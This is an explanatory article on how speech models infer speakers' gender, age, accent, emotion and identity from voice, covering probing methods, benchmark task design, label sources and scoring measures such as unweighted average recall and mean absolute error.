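# Inferring Gender, Age, Accent, Emotion and Identity from Voice: How Speech Models Are Probed for Speaker Traits

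## What speech reveals beyond words, and how models are probed for it

A speech model is a program, today almost always a neural network, that takes recorded speech as input. Some models transcribe the words, some compare a voice with a stored one, and some hold a conversation. In every case the recording carries information about the speaker as well as the message, including roughly how old the person is, where they learned the language, what mood they are in and often who they are. Researchers test how much of this information models pick up and whether it affects their output. These tests are usually called "probing", a term with two quite different meanings.

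Suppose a customer phones a shop and says, "The kettle I ordered on the third arrived cracked, and I'd like a refund, please." The words state the request, the product, the order date and the fault, all of which a clerk could learn from an email. On the phone, the clerk can also guess that the caller is a woman past sixty, from Glasgow, more tired than angry, and calling from a busy street. The clerk may even recognize her as the person who rang on Monday. According to *Vox-Profile* (2025), a benchmark for predicting speaker attributes, even brief stretches of voice carry information of this kind, including clues to the speaker's surroundings.

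Words can also reveal a speaker's traits. If the caller had mentioned her late husband or her pension, a program working from a transcript could have guessed her sex or age, so test designers try to separate questions about the speaker from questions about the message. *LLaSO* (2025), a research framework for speech and language models, does this with its "speaker-centric" and "content-centric" tasks.

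### Paralinguistic information, traits and states

Paralinguistic information is what a voice conveys beyond the words: tone, pitch, pace, emotion and signs of who is speaking. *Paralinguistics in speech and language*, a survey of the field by Schuller, Steidl and colleagues (2013), defines it more broadly as whatever accompanies the verbal message. That includes a cough between two words and the high pitch of an anxious speaker, but also a choice of word that reveals the speaker's attitude or social class. The narrower definition is more useful for testing speech models, because a transcript preserves word choice but loses the other cues.

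The voice carries this information because speaking is a physical act. Aalto University's textbook chapter *Paralinguistic speech processing* gives several examples. Stress tightens the muscles of the larynx, which makes the vocal folds vibrate faster. This rate of vibration, called the fundamental frequency, is the main thing listeners hear as pitch. A heavy cold changes how the vocal tract resonates. The tract lengthens in childhood, and the vocal folds keep changing into old age.

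Phoneticians faced the problem of separating speaker from message long before there were speech models to test. *The perception of vowel sounds*, a University of Edinburgh thesis, distinguishes the phonetic quality of a sound, which conveys information as part of a shared code, from its personal quality, which conveys information only about the individual. In one of its experiments, listeners identified the same synthetic sound differently depending on which version of an introductory sentence came before it. The vowel they heard depended on how its resonant frequencies compared with those of other vowels from the same speaker. Listeners therefore need some estimate of the speaker to get the words right. A transcription program plausibly needs one too, which is one reason to expect speaker information even inside models built only to transcribe speech.

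Speaker traits, such as identity and accent, are stable over years, while speaker states, such as emotion, change within minutes. Schuller and colleagues place sleepiness, drunkenness, illness and depressed mood somewhere in between. Recent work keeps the same division under slightly different names. *Vox-Profile* separates "static" traits (age, sex, accent, voice quality) from "dynamic" ones (emotion, fluency), and *Probing Neural Audio Codecs with Speaker Traits and Speech Characteristics* (2026) contrasts relatively stable speaker traits with dynamic properties such as emotion.

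How much speech a test needs depends on how long the trait or state lasts. Aalto University recommends short recordings for emotion, which may not last beyond an utterance, and longer ones for health, since one sentence is likely to mislead. Some sounds can mark either a trait or a state. Creaky voice, an irregular low rattle of the vocal folds, may signal boredom in one speaker and be a lifelong habit in another. Schuller and colleagues point out that it is very hard to make out any other meaning of creak in a habitual creaker. A test that uses one clip per person cannot distinguish these two cases.

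### From phonetics to shared competitions

For much of the twentieth century, linguists treated all this as marginal. In 1933 the American linguist Leonard Bloomfield called research on the social use of pitch "an investigation scarcely begun". Kenneth Pike, another American linguist, observed in 1945 that anger, happiness, age and sex all affect intonation. The terms "paralanguage" and "paralinguistics" appeared in the middle of the century, perhaps first in George Trager's work in 1958, and David Crystal developed them over the next two decades. Schuller and colleagues, who recount this history, see a parallel in engineering, where speech recognition began with single words and carefully read sentences and only later moved to spontaneous speech.

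Attempts to estimate age and gender automatically go back to the 1950s, and their scores were hard to compare. One group sorted speakers into over and under sixty with 96.6% accuracy, but always answering "over sixty" would have scored 88%. Another study estimated age from recordings of a single Swedish word. Its programs were off by 14.5 years on average, and human listeners by 8.9.

Interspeech, a large annual conference on speech research, has hosted a shared competition in paralinguistics every year since 2009. The organisers' motive was that most such tasks had no agreed evaluation procedure, as Schuller, Steidl and colleagues (2010) explain in *The INTERSPEECH 2010 paralinguistic challenge*. That year's entrants had to place speakers in one of four age groups, classify voices as female, male or child, and rate how interested a speaker sounded. The age and gender tasks used 47 hours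 of German telephone speech from 945 people, in utterances averaging 2.58 seconds. The organisers withheld the test labels and allowed each team two attempts. Aalto University notes that researchers have usually treated speaker recognition, the task of recognizing who is speaking, as a separate problem. It has its own tools, which are now often used alongside those of paralinguistics.

### How sound becomes numbers

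A microphone measures air pressure thousands of times a second. At 16,000 measurements a second, a common rate for speech, four seconds of the refund call become a waveform of 64,000 numbers. A single measurement reveals little, so software cuts the waveform into short overlapping frames, typically 25 milliseconds long with a new one starting every 10 milliseconds. For each frame, it computes the energy in each frequency band. There are commonly 80 bands, spaced to match human hearing (the "mel" scale). Placed side by side, the frames form a picture called a spectrogram, about 400 columns by 80 rows for these four seconds, in which pitch and the resonances of the mouth appear as stripes.

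Older systems summarised the frames as a fixed list of statistics. For the standard feature set of the 2010 competition, software took 38 measurements per frame, such as loudness and pitch, and added the rate of change of each, which made 76. It then computed 21 statistics of each over the whole clip, such as the mean, the spread and the extremes, for a total of 1,596. The organisers dropped 16 that held no information and added two others, which left 1,582 numbers per recording, whatever its length. An ordinary classifier took these numbers as input.

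A neural network replaces the chosen statistics with layers. Each layer takes a vector, or list of numbers, for each frame and outputs a new one. In the transformer layers that most current models use, the new vector also depends on the other frames, so after a few layers the vector for an instant of sound can reflect the whole sentence. Pasad, Chou and Livescu (2021), in *Layer-wise Analysis of a Self-supervised Speech Representation Model*, examined the layers of one such model, wav2vec 2.0. The earliest layers closely resembled mel features. Later layers contained information about speech sounds, then word identity, then some word meaning, and the deepest layers became more similar to the input again.

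### Three kinds of model

Self-supervised speech models learn from unlabelled audio by predicting parts of it that are hidden during training. wav2vec 2.0 learns to pick the true hidden segment from a set of decoys. HuBERT training first sorts sounds into clusters automatically, then teaches the model to predict the cluster of each hidden stretch. WavLM is also trained to cope with noise, and *Recent Advances in Speech Language Models* (Cui, Yu and colleagues, 2024) reports that this helps with verifying a speaker's identity and separating voices. Although this training uses no gender or age labels, these models are now a usual starting point for predicting both. *ParaLBench* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) compares 14 such general-purpose audio models and their relatives on 13 paralinguistic tasks.

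Speaker-embedding models have the narrower purpose of distinguishing speakers. They turn a recording of any length into a single vector, called a speaker embedding, and are trained to place recordings of the same person close together. Well-known designs include x-vectors and ECAPA-TDNN. The shop's phone system could use such a model to compare today's caller with Monday's by measuring the distance between their vectors. The vectors also hold information beyond identity. *Vox-Profile* describes an accent classifier built on ECAPA-TDNN that did well at telling American, Canadian and British English apart.

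Audio language models write text answers to questions about sound. *Heard but Not Heeded* (Koduru, Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual design. An audio encoder, often derived from OpenAI's transcription model Whisper, turns the waveform into vectors. A projector, which may be a single matrix, converts those vectors to the language model's input format. In Alibaba's Qwen2-Audio, it maps vectors of 1,280 numbers to vectors of 4,096. The language model, also called the decoder, then writes the answer.

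Developers have two other ways to build a system that answers speech. They can transcribe the call and give the text to an ordinary language model, but then, as Cui and colleagues stress, the tone of voice never reaches the model. This is a drawback for an assistant meant to notice distress, though it gives the caller some crude privacy protection. Developers can also leave out the encoder. Google's Gemma-4-12B cuts the waveform into 40-millisecond slices and projects each one straight into the language model, whose 48 layers do all the remaining processing.

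### Two senses of "probing"

In its older technical sense, a probe is a small classifier that researchers train on the internal vectors of a finished model. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) compares probes to thermometers that take measurements at many points in a network without disturbing it. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) gives a formal definition, in which *f* is the original model, *f_l(x)* is the set of vectors that its layer *l* produces for an input *x*, and the probe is a second function *g* that maps *f_l(x)* to some property *z*. In the refund example, *x* is the recording and *z* might be the caller's gender. Researchers freeze *f*, train *g* on recordings whose speakers' gender they know, and score *g* on other recordings.

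Repeating this at every layer shows where a property is easiest to read. Rahul, B. S. and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-wise Linear Probing of an Encoder-free Audio-capable Language Model*, did so for Gemma-4-12B with 4,620 recorded English sentences. Gender, identity and dialect were easiest to read in the early-to-middle layers. In deeper layers, identity became much harder to read, while gender declined less. The pattern differs between models. *Do speech foundation models perceive speaker similarity as humans do?* (2026) summarizes earlier work in which the middle layers were best for identifying speakers. In *Beyond Decodability* (2026), the identity probe improved towards the later layers of a general-purpose speech model, with a dip in the middle, but got worse towards the later layers of a version tuned for transcription. Even there it did better than always guessing the most common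 answer, so training for transcription had weakened the identity information without removing it.

The other sense of probing is a behavioural test in which the researcher plays the recording to the model, asks "Is the speaker a man or a woman?" and scores the reply. *LLaSO* uses the word this way. The test works only on models that produce answers, which rules out wav2vec 2.0 and speaker embeddings without modification.

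A probe's success does not imply that the model will answer correctly when asked about the same trait. Belinkov points out that the probe *g* is trained separately from the model *f*, so a successful probe shows that the information is in the vectors but not whether *f* uses it. Koduru and colleagues compared the two kinds of test on recordings of the same sentences in seven speaking styles, including happy, sad and whispered. At best, probes on the encoders identified the style correctly 82–85% of the time for speakers they had not been trained on. When asked to describe the tone, three audio language models were right 20%, 23% and 54% of the time, against 14% for guessing. Some of that gap comes from the comparison itself, since the probes had learned the seven labels, while the models replied in free text that the researchers then sorted into categories. But the same procedure gave Qwen2.5-Omni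 94% on whispering and Qwen2-Audio 1%, so the scoring cannot explain all of the gap. The study covered only style, not identity or accent. For gender, *Text Dominance in Paralinguistic Conflict* (Banerjee, Guntakala and colleagues, 2026) reports perfect probe accuracy inside Qwen2-Audio, although the model's answers still tended to follow the text when text and voice disagreed.

A correct answer doesn't show that a model inferred a trait from the voice, since the caller may have mentioned her husband. A probe may also fail on information that is present in a form it can't easily read. When Rahul and colleagues tried to predict pitch from Gemma's vectors, they got an R² of −0.02 at the input, where 0 is no better than guessing the average and 1 is perfect. Four layers later the score was 0.93, even though the waveform contained the pitch from the start. Alain and Bengio explain that layers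 cannot add information about the input but can rearrange it so that a simple classifier can use it. A low probe score therefore shows only that the information is hard to read at that layer, and a model's refusal to answer is even weaker evidence about what its vectors contain.

These inferences matter because the caller chose her words but could not keep her age, accent or tiredness out of her voice, as she could have in an email. Koduru and colleagues add that a voice can also give signals about physical and mental health. Companies have long been interested in such inferences. The age groups in the 2010 competition followed market considerations, such as how a call centre might steer its dialogue with different customers, rather than stages in the ageing of the voice. Someone who asks for a refund has not agreed to be sorted in this way, and may never learn that it happened or that it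 affected how the shop treated her. Even if the model declines to guess her age, anyone with access to its internal vectors can train a probe to do so.

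## Sorting tasks into speaker-centric and content-centric

To test whether a model infers speaker traits, researchers must first decide which tasks are about the speaker. *LLaSO*, released in August 2025, includes a benchmark called LLaSO-Eval with 20 tasks, of which one is transcription and one is general question answering. *LLaSO* classes the other 18 as paralinguistic and divides them equally into speaker-centric tasks, which capture traits "independent of the message being delivered", and content-centric tasks, which concern the content or context of the audio, "irrespective of speaker identity".

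In the speaker-centric tasks, a model must classify the speaker's gender or accent, estimate age, recognize an emotion, rate its intensity, verify who is speaking, detect synthetic speech, or score the pronunciation of a word or sentence. In the content-centric tasks, it must transcribe phonemes (the distinct sounds that make up words), recognize short spoken commands, identify what the speaker wants done (intent prediction), pick out names, dates and other specific items (entity extraction), or label a vocal sound such as a cough. The last four content-centric tasks use single musical notes, and the model must identify the instrument, the kind of source that produced the note, its pitch, and how hard the player struck it.

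Some of these placements are obvious. The refund caller's gender doesn't depend on what she ordered, and the product she names, a kettle, doesn't depend on who is speaking. Others are odd, since a trombone note contains no message and a synthetic voice may not belong to a real person.

### Changing the words, then the speaker

A sharper way to sort a task is to change the words and the speaker separately and see which change should alter the right answer. In the first case, the refund caller says something new, such as "What time do you close on Sunday?" In the second, a young man from Texas reads her original sentence. The right answer to "Is the speaker a woman?" changes only with the speaker, so the task is speaker-centric. "What did the customer order?" is content-centric because its answer depends on the words instead.

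The test concerns the correct answer, which may differ from the model's. If a model's answer about a speaker's gender changes when only the words have changed, the model has made a mistake, and the substitution shows that the words caused it. *Voice or Stereotype?* (2026) used this method with synthetic voices, after checking that the text did not alter how male or female they sounded. The models got the speaker's gender wrong in 90% of cases where the content contradicted a gender stereotype, compared with 2% where it matched one.

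### What the audio adds to the transcript

The same distinction has a mathematical form. Let *A* be the audio, *T* its transcript and *Y* the right answer. The mutual information *I(A;Y)* is the number of bits by which hearing the audio reduces uncertainty about the answer. The voice's own contribution is then

*I(A;Y) − I(T;Y)*

Suppose that half of the shop's callers are women, so a clerk starts with one bit of uncertainty about a caller's gender. If reading the transcript lets the clerk guess correctly 60% of the time, it removes about 0.03 bits. If listening to the recording raises that to 99%, the recording removes about 0.92 bits, so the voice adds about 0.89 bits. An accurate transcript identifies the product ordered as well as the recording does, so the voice adds nothing for that task.

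Billa (2026), in *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis*, calls this difference the acoustic surplus and describes tasks where it is close to zero as "text-sufficient". Yadavalli, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *What Do Prosody and Text Convey?*, estimated it for three properties of single English sentences from television and podcasts. They measured how uncertain the labels were, trained one classifier on the audio and another on the text, and subtracted the uncertainty that remained with each. The audio added 0.46 bits about which of ten emotions a sentence expressed, 0.38 bits about whether it was a question and 0.20 bits about whether it was sarcastic. The audio held over ten times as much information as the text about emotion and sarcasm, but only 2.4 times as much about questions, because English word order often marks a question.

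These figures depend on the classifiers. A weak text classifier leaves uncertainty that a better one would remove, which makes the voice's share look too large. The text models here were from the GPT-2 family, which is old and small, and Yadavalli and colleagues acknowledge that larger ones might extract more information. They also expect that including earlier sentences from the conversation would make the text more informative. They were studying prosody, the melody and rhythm of speech, so they treated accent and speaker identity as mostly irrelevant information left in the audio. A test for speaker traits would use those traits as the target *Y*.

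The table applies both criteria to eight common tasks and lists phonemes twice. In the third column, the new speaker differs from the old one in the trait concerned. The last column is a judgement informed by the studies in this section.

| Task | Same speaker, new words | Same words, new speaker | What the audio adds to an accurate transcript |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | Answer stays | Answer changes | Nearly everything |
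| Identity | Stays | Changes | Most of it |
| Accent | Stays | Changes | Most of it, apart from dialect words |
| Age | Stays | Changes | Nearly everything |
| Emotion | May change | May change | Often much, but it varies with the recordings |
| Intent | Changes | Usually stays | Usually little |
| Entity extraction | Changes | Stays | Almost nothing |
| Phonemes, as in a dictionary | Changes | Stays | Almost nothing |
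| Phonemes, as actually pronounced | Changes | May change | The speaker's own pronunciation |

### Where the sorting fails

Emotion fits neither category well because it is a temporary state. The caller might make her request calmly on Tuesday and repeat it word for word, angrily, on Thursday, so the correct answer changes even though the speaker and the words do not. Testing for emotion therefore needs a third substitution, in which one person says the same sentence in different ways, as in the recordings of seven speaking styles that Koduru and colleagues used.

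Emotion also lies partly in the words. Billa tested several systems on 2,610 lines of dialogue from the television series *Friends*, each with one of seven emotion labels. A pipeline that transcribed the audio and gave only the text to a language model was right 51.8% of the time. Four models that took in the audio directly scored between 30.2% and 51.9%, so access to the voice brought essentially no gain. This is compatible with the large acoustic surplus that Yadavalli and colleagues found, because their classifiers had learned from labelled podcast speech and so came closer to measuring what the audio contains, while Billa measured what ready-made models get out of it. Scriptwriters may also put more of a character's feelings into the lines than people do in ordinary talk. An emotion score of 50% on such material is therefore poor evidence that a model has used the voice.

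Transcripts also contain information about stable traits. In *SPARC*, Tsaprazlis, Yi and colleagues (2026) used podcast transcripts from more than 12,500 speakers. They gave a language model about 200 words by an unknown speaker and 20 utterances by a known one, then asked how likely it was that the two were the same person. When the passages came from different episodes, the two best models had equal error rates of 0.25 to 0.29. (The equal error rate is the error rate at the threshold where false matches and false rejections are equally common; guessing gives 0.5.) When both came from the same episode, which makes topic a weaker clue, the rates rose to 0.32 and 0.35. Transcripts were less informative about sex, with error rates of 0.38 and 0.42 across episodes, and revealed almost nothing about age. The age result is hard to interpret because a classifier had assigned the age labels from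 the voice, and human judges agreed with it only 64% of the time in a sample of recordings.

The right answer to "Who is speaking?" stays the same whatever the person says, but what they say is still evidence for it. The substitution test shows what determines the answer, and the information measure shows where the evidence is. A benchmark can pass the substitution test and still let a model score well without using the voice, if some speakers in it always talk about gardening and others about football.

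Accent is a speaker trait, but it alters the sounds that a content-centric task asks the model to write down. A Glaswegian and a Texan pronounce the "r" in "third" differently, and some accents drop it altogether. *LLaSO* mostly avoids this problem by taking its phoneme labels from Phonemizer, a program that converts written text into a standard pronunciation, so the labels don't depend on how the speaker pronounced the words. A model could therefore do well by transcribing the sentence and looking up each word, while one that accurately reported a regional pronunciation would lose marks.

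Pronunciation scoring, which *LLaSO* counts as speaker-centric, depends on both the speaker and the words. The recordings come from people speaking English as a second language. A learner may pronounce "cat" perfectly and stumble over "third", so the correct score can change when the speaker stays the same. Because the score describes one attempt at one piece of text, it is a poor guide to any lasting trait. The musical tasks depend on neither the speaker nor the words, so the test of substituting one or the other can't be applied to them. *LLaSO* counts them as content-centric, seemingly because it has no third group for sounds that aren't speech.

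The word "paralinguistic" is another difficulty. If it means what a voice conveys beyond the words, then intent prediction and entity extraction hardly belong under it, because a good transcript of the refund call gives both the request and the product. In another benchmark, Zhang and colleagues define paralinguistics as everything in speech except the text content, which excludes entity extraction, and group their tasks by whether they concern short-, medium- or long-term characteristics. *An Open-Source Toolkit for Holistic Evaluation of Large Audio Language Models* (2025) reports that SUPERB, a 2021 benchmark for speech models, sorts tasks into content, speaker, semantics and paralinguistics. With these four categories, intent can go under semantics, and emotion need not be grouped with identity.

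Even so, text alone doesn't always show a speaker's intent. "You're sending a refund" is a statement if the pitch falls at the end and a question if it rises, and the 0.38 bits that Yadavalli and colleagues measured for questions come from cues like this. They had removed the punctuation from their transcripts. When a transcription program adds a question mark, the text already contains some of the information from the voice.

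Whether a task is speaker-centric or content-centric can also depend on its instructions. In *Personalization Without Stereotyping*, Ambilduke, Brun and colleagues (2026) built a test in which a speaker asks for a product recommendation and the options differ only in a gender marker, such as a men's or a women's razor. When the instructions explicitly ask the model to personalize its answer using the voice, the right option changes with the speaker even though the words are identical. Without such instructions, they hold that a speaker's gender or age should make no difference, and they count stereotyped answers as bias. They note that another benchmark, ParaS2S, rewards gender-tailored replies that nobody requested. Measurement can't settle whether a change of speaker should change the answer in such cases, because that depends on how an assistant ought to behave.

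### Eleven models on both groups of tasks

*LLaSO* also compared how well models handle the two groups. It tested ten models from other developers and its own LLaSO-Base on the benchmark's 15,044 samples. For the 18 paralinguistic tasks, each model received a written instruction and a recording. Most datasets supplied 100 or 200 recordings per task, but intent prediction and entity extraction used 569.

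The team measured accuracy on tasks whose instructions gave a fixed list of labels, and counted a reply as wrong if it contained anything other than one correct label. They used error rates for phonemes and spoken commands, and average error for pitch. For intent and entities, another language model, GPT-4o mini, compared each reply with a reference answer and scored it from 1 to 5. The team also recorded an abstention rate, the share of replies to fixed-list questions in which a model refused, went off topic or failed to choose a listed label.

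| Task and measure | Qwen2-Audio | Kimi-Audio | LLaSO-Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Speaker-centric* | | | |
| Gender, accuracy on four datasets | 0.67–1.00 | 0.66–0.98 | 0.76–0.99 |
| Accent, accuracy on three datasets | 0.05–0.16 | 0.20–0.38 | 0.52–0.83 |
| Emotion, accuracy on two datasets | 0.24–0.30 | 0.32–0.52 | 0.17–0.26 |
| Speaker verification, accuracy | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.32 |
| *Content-centric* | | | |
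| Intent, mark from 1 to 5 | 2.52 | 2.05 | 3.93 |
| Entity extraction, mark from 1 to 5 | 2.73 | 3.57 | 3.57 |
| Phonemes, error rate (lower is better) | 1.19 | 1.58 | 0.03 |
| Instrument, accuracy | 0.60 | 0.26 | 0.50 |
| Force of a musical note, accuracy | 0.02 | 0.19 | 0.18 |

Most models had higher average scores on the content-centric tasks and abstained less often on them. The *LLaSO* team suggests that these tasks are closer to the meaning of the words, which language models are built to process, while speaker-centric tasks require a model to infer hidden attributes. This is plausible and fits Billa's finding that the models he examined worked largely from an internal version of the transcript. The individual scores support the explanation less well. Qwen2-Audio scored at least 0.95 on three of the four gender datasets. On intent prediction, the content-centric task where a language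 model should have the greatest advantage, none of the ten outside models scored above 2.52 out of 5.

Some of the gap may come from how the team put such different scores on one scale. It used min-max normalization, which ordinarily gives the worst model on a task 0, the best 1 and the others proportionate values in between. A single terrible score can therefore make every other model look good. On spoken commands, Llama-Omni had a word error rate of 20.19, or about twenty errors per word, while LLaSO-Base had 0.04. GLM-4-Voice had 1.00, the score for a blank answer, which becomes 0.95 when normalized across the eleven models. The phoneme task has the same problem to a lesser degree, with a blank answer getting about 0.68. Both tasks are in the content-centric group. The speaker-centric group has little room for outliers this large because its main measure is accuracy, which cannot exceed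 1.

Leaving unusable replies out of the scoring also improves some content-centric results. On pitch prediction, Qwen2-Audio had an average error of 19.02, the third best of the eleven models. *LLaSO* reports that 41 of the model's 112 replies were empty and another 30 contained only a full stop. The calculation skips replies without a usable number, so the score is based on at most 41 recordings.

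The abstention figures support the team's explanation even less. Abstention rates exist only for tasks with a fixed list of labels, and only four content-centric tasks have one: vocal sounds, instruments, the source of a note and the force of a note. None of these involves words, so if models abstained less on them than on questions about speakers, the reason can't be that language models are good with meaning.

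Differences in training also complicate the comparison between the two groups. LLaSO-Base was trained on the collection that supplied the benchmark. The team kept the test samples separate, but the tasks, source datasets and style of instruction were the same. On accent, LLaSO-Base scored 0.52 to 0.83, and no other model exceeded 0.38. Its lead was just as large on spoken commands and phonemes, so this overlap helped with both speaker-centric and content-centric tasks, though it did little for emotion. The other models had been trained on different sets of tasks, and some mistook one task for another. Asked to extract entities, Typhoon-Audio once replied that the speaker was female. *LLaSO* found that models with more training tasks generally scored higher and abstained less, so part of the gap between the groups may reflect which tasks developers chose for training.

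A fairer comparison would hold the answer format and the number of options constant. Billa's study comes close with two tasks that each offer two choices: whether a sentence is positive or negative, and whether a speaker is sarcastic. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash was right 89.7% of the time on sentiment and 68.1% on sarcasm, and the other three speech models had gaps of at least 21 percentage points in the same direction. That favours the view that speech models get answers more easily from words than from the voice. However, the sentiment recordings used clean synthetic speech, while the sarcasm clips came from television. Sarcasm is also a property of an utterance rather than of a person.

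A single average across speaker-centric tasks can hide large differences between traits and between groups of speakers, as tests of newer models show. Ambilduke and colleagues examined eight recent models, including Qwen3-Omni and Voxtral. Most transcribed speech and answered spoken questions about equally well across demographic groups, and most identified gender accurately. Age was much harder, and five of the eight struggled to recognize elderly speakers. *Demographic and Linguistic Bias Evaluation in Omnimodal Language Models* (2026) found a similar pattern in recordings from Common Voice, a public collection of volunteers' speech. Its Qwen model got 88.7% of genders right but only 43.8% of ages, even with a five-year margin either way. It got the age right for 77.5% of speakers aged 18 to 29 and 3.3% of those over fifty. A Phi model tested on the same recordings got 21.9% of genders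 right and did not correctly identify any of the men.

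## Choosing labels, recordings and scores for each trait

Qwen's guesses about speakers over fifty were marked wrong because they didn't match the ages those speakers gave when they recorded sentences for Common Voice. Every such score compares a model's answer with a label, and labels come from different sources. A label may be the speaker's own report, a listener's impression, the emotion a director asked an actor to portray, or the name of the person in a video. Testers need to know the source because a model can agree closely with a label that describes the speaker poorly.

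### Gender

Pitch is the strongest cue to gender. Testosterone lengthens and thickens the vocal folds at puberty, so men's folds typically vibrate around 120 times a second in conversation and women's around 200. Men also have longer vocal tracts on average, which lowers the resonances of their vowels. The ranges overlap, and they hardly differ before puberty.

Common Voice volunteers state their own gender. Two older collections of read speech, VCTK (110 English speakers, about 400 sentences each) and TIMIT (630 Americans, ten sentences each), also list each speaker's gender. VocalSound, a collection of volunteers' laughs, sighs, coughs and sneezes, is useful because it contains no words, so a model can't infer gender from a transcript.

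The task is close to solved for adult voices with these labels. *Vox-Profile* trained classifiers on top of several general speech models and got 98.0% right with the largest version of Whisper and 94.3% with the smallest. *VoxKnesset* (Marmor, Zulti and colleagues, 2026) reached 99.9% on speeches by members of the Israeli parliament.

A coin toss would get half of these answers right, but it is the wrong baseline for a parliament, where most speakers are men. In the *VoxKnesset* data, always giving the commoner answer would have been right 86% of the time. Imagine 100 clips with the same balance and a weak program that sorts them like this:

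| | Classified as a man | Classified as a woman | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 86 men | 85 | 1 | 98.8% |
| 14 women | 10 | 4 | 28.6% |

A table like this is called a confusion matrix. Accuracy is the share of all answers that are right. Here it is 89 out of 100, even though the program misclassified ten of the 14 women. Recall is the share of one group that the program gets right. Unweighted average recall is the mean of the groups' recalls, so the 14 women count as much as the 86 men. It is 63.7% here, against 50% for a program that always answers "man". *Vox-Profile* uses a related score, macro F1, which is the mean of the groups' F1 scores. A group's F1 combines its recall, *R*, with its precision, *P*, the share of answers naming that group that are right. The formula is 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*). The program's F1 is 0.94 for men and 0.42 for women, so its macro F1 is 0.68.

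Real benchmarks have the same problem. Zhang and colleagues tested models on MELD, a dataset of dialogue from *Friends* with seven emotion labels. Several models had an accuracy of 48.1% but an unweighted average recall of only 14.3%, or one in seven, which is what a program would score by giving every line the same label.

High scores for gender also depend on leaving out speakers who are hard to classify. *Vox-Profile* uses two labels, male and female, and describes them as biological sex. It acknowledges that voices don't always fit these labels, especially those of young children and people with atypical voices. Part of its data comes from Common Voice, where the label is the gender volunteers reported. Sex and reported gender match for most people but may differ for transgender speakers, and neither label is right for a non-binary speaker.

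A classifier picks up the effects of hormones and voice training, neither of which determines a person's gender. Testosterone treatment lowers a transgender man's voice, often into the usual male range. Oestrogen does not raise the voice of a transgender woman who went through male puberty, though she may change her pitch and resonance with training. If transgender speakers made up 1% of a test set, a program could misclassify all of them and still be 99% accurate. A tester therefore has to decide whether the label means sex recorded at birth, the gender a person states, or the gender that listeners hear, and recruit enough people for whom these differ.

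Some labels come from other models. For *Spoken DialogSum*, Lu, Gao and colleagues (2025) generated 160 hours of synthetic conversation using sample voices whose age and gender a pretrained classifier had estimated. GPT-4o mini chose an emotion for each utterance from the script. Such a corpus is large and cheap to produce, but a model tested on its gender labels is scored on how often it agrees with the classifier.

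### Age

Age labels range from official records to software estimates. Marmor's team took birth years from parliamentary records. Other researchers added ages to VoxCeleb, a large collection of celebrity speech from YouTube, by matching its speakers with online profiles. VoxAging's developers assigned age groups with software that estimates age from faces, so that collection's labels contain the software's mistakes.

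*Vox-Profile* argues that predicting exact age from speech is an ill-posed task, because sex, anatomy and speaking habits all affect how a voice ages, and human listeners judge age in broad intervals. It therefore uses three bands: under 30, 30 to 60, and over 60. Voices change little between early adulthood and about 60 and more noticeably after that, which gives the upper boundary some physical basis.

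Scoring by age band also ignores how far off a guess is. With a boundary at 30, guessing 31 for someone aged 29 counts as an error, but guessing 31 for someone aged 59 does not. Even with three bands, the best *Vox-Profile* classifier was right only 69.5% of the time. More than half of its training clips came from the middle band, so if the test clips had a similar mix, always answering "30 to 60" would have scored above 50%.

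The usual score for age in years is the mean absolute error, the average size of the mistake regardless of direction. If a model guesses 62 for someone aged 66 and 70 for someone aged 65, the errors are four and five years, so the mean absolute error is 4.5 years. Marmor and colleagues trained simple predictors on vectors from WavLM and tested them on speakers who were not in the training data. The error was 4.6 years on TIMIT, 6.3 on the parliamentary speeches and 7.3 on celebrity interviews.

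The error grew when a model trained on three corpora was tested on a fourth. It was 7.6 years for the parliamentary speeches but 14.2 for one of the other corpora, where R² was −2.52, meaning the predictions were far worse than guessing the average age. Differences in language, recording equipment and speakers' ages could all contribute.

Marmor's team also had recordings of the same politicians up to 15 years apart. A predictor that measures ageing should give estimates about ten years higher for the same speaker a decade later. The predictors trained on differences between people gave estimates that rose by one or two years, however much time had passed, so they had mostly not learned how an individual voice changes. Models trained on pairs of recordings of one speaker did better, predicting gaps of about 8.5 to 10 years when the true gap was 14. Part of what these models detected may be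 changes in the parliament's recording equipment, which the team could not separate from ageing.

A small error in years can still be a poor result if the speakers are all about the same age. *Three Invisible Failure Modes in Speech-Based Age Estimation for Child Safety* (Stewart, Kraus and colleagues, 2026) tested several audio language models on six-second clips of 28 children aged five to ten. Gemini 2.5 Flash was off by 1.5 years on average, while answering "seven" every time would have been off by 1.1. Gemini's estimates did tend to rise with the children's real ages (a correlation of 0.54), so the model had detected some information about age.

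The form of the question also changed the results. When asked a yes-or-no question about age, Nvidia's Nemotron model answered that the speaker was over 13 for 39.5% of the clips of children speaking spontaneously. When asked for a number instead, it gave an age over 13 for only 8.9% of the same clips. A product's choice of question would therefore change how it treats many of these children.

A tester must also decide how to count refusals, and readers need to know that rule to interpret the error rate. On six-second clips of older children, GPT-4o wrongly placed the speaker over 13 in 42.5% of the answers it gave. If the product treats users as children after a refusal, the error rate falls to 14.7%. If it treats them as adults, the rate rises to 80.1%.

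The same study shows that audio can be corrupted before it reaches the model. Gemini's average estimate for the five- to ten-year-olds was initially 36.8 years, and its explanations described the resonant pitch of mature adult voices. A faulty version of the software library that sent the audio had encoded it twice, so the model received an unreadable string of characters. After an update, its estimate for one seven-year-old fell from 48 to 7. The researchers had spent months testing other possible causes, including background noise, before they examined the data the library was sending.

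### Accent

Accents differ in vowel quality, in which consonants speakers pronounce or drop, and in rhythm and melody. People who learned English later in life carry over sounds and stress patterns from their first language. Corpora label accents in incompatible ways. Common Voice volunteers describe their own accents, TIMIT assigns each speaker to one of eight American dialects, and corpora of second-language speakers usually record the first language.

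*Vox-Profile* combines 11 corpora by translating their labels into a common list. The list distinguishes English, Scottish, Welsh, Irish and Northern Irish speakers, and groups some second-language speakers by the family of their first language, such as Slavic or Romance. *Vox-Profile* excludes clips labelled only "British" because the label doesn't specify a region, and puts Finnish speakers and most African speakers in "Other" for lack of data.

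With three broad groups (North America, the British Isles and everyone else), the two best models were right about 93% of the time. With 16 narrower accents, the best was right 75.8% of the time and had a macro F1 of 0.724. On recordings from VCTK, the system's accuracy was 72.6% but its macro F1 was only 0.423, so it did badly on some of the rarer accents. In merged corpora, some accents come mainly from one or two collections, so a classifier could learn the sound of a microphone or a reading task and appear to have learned the accent.

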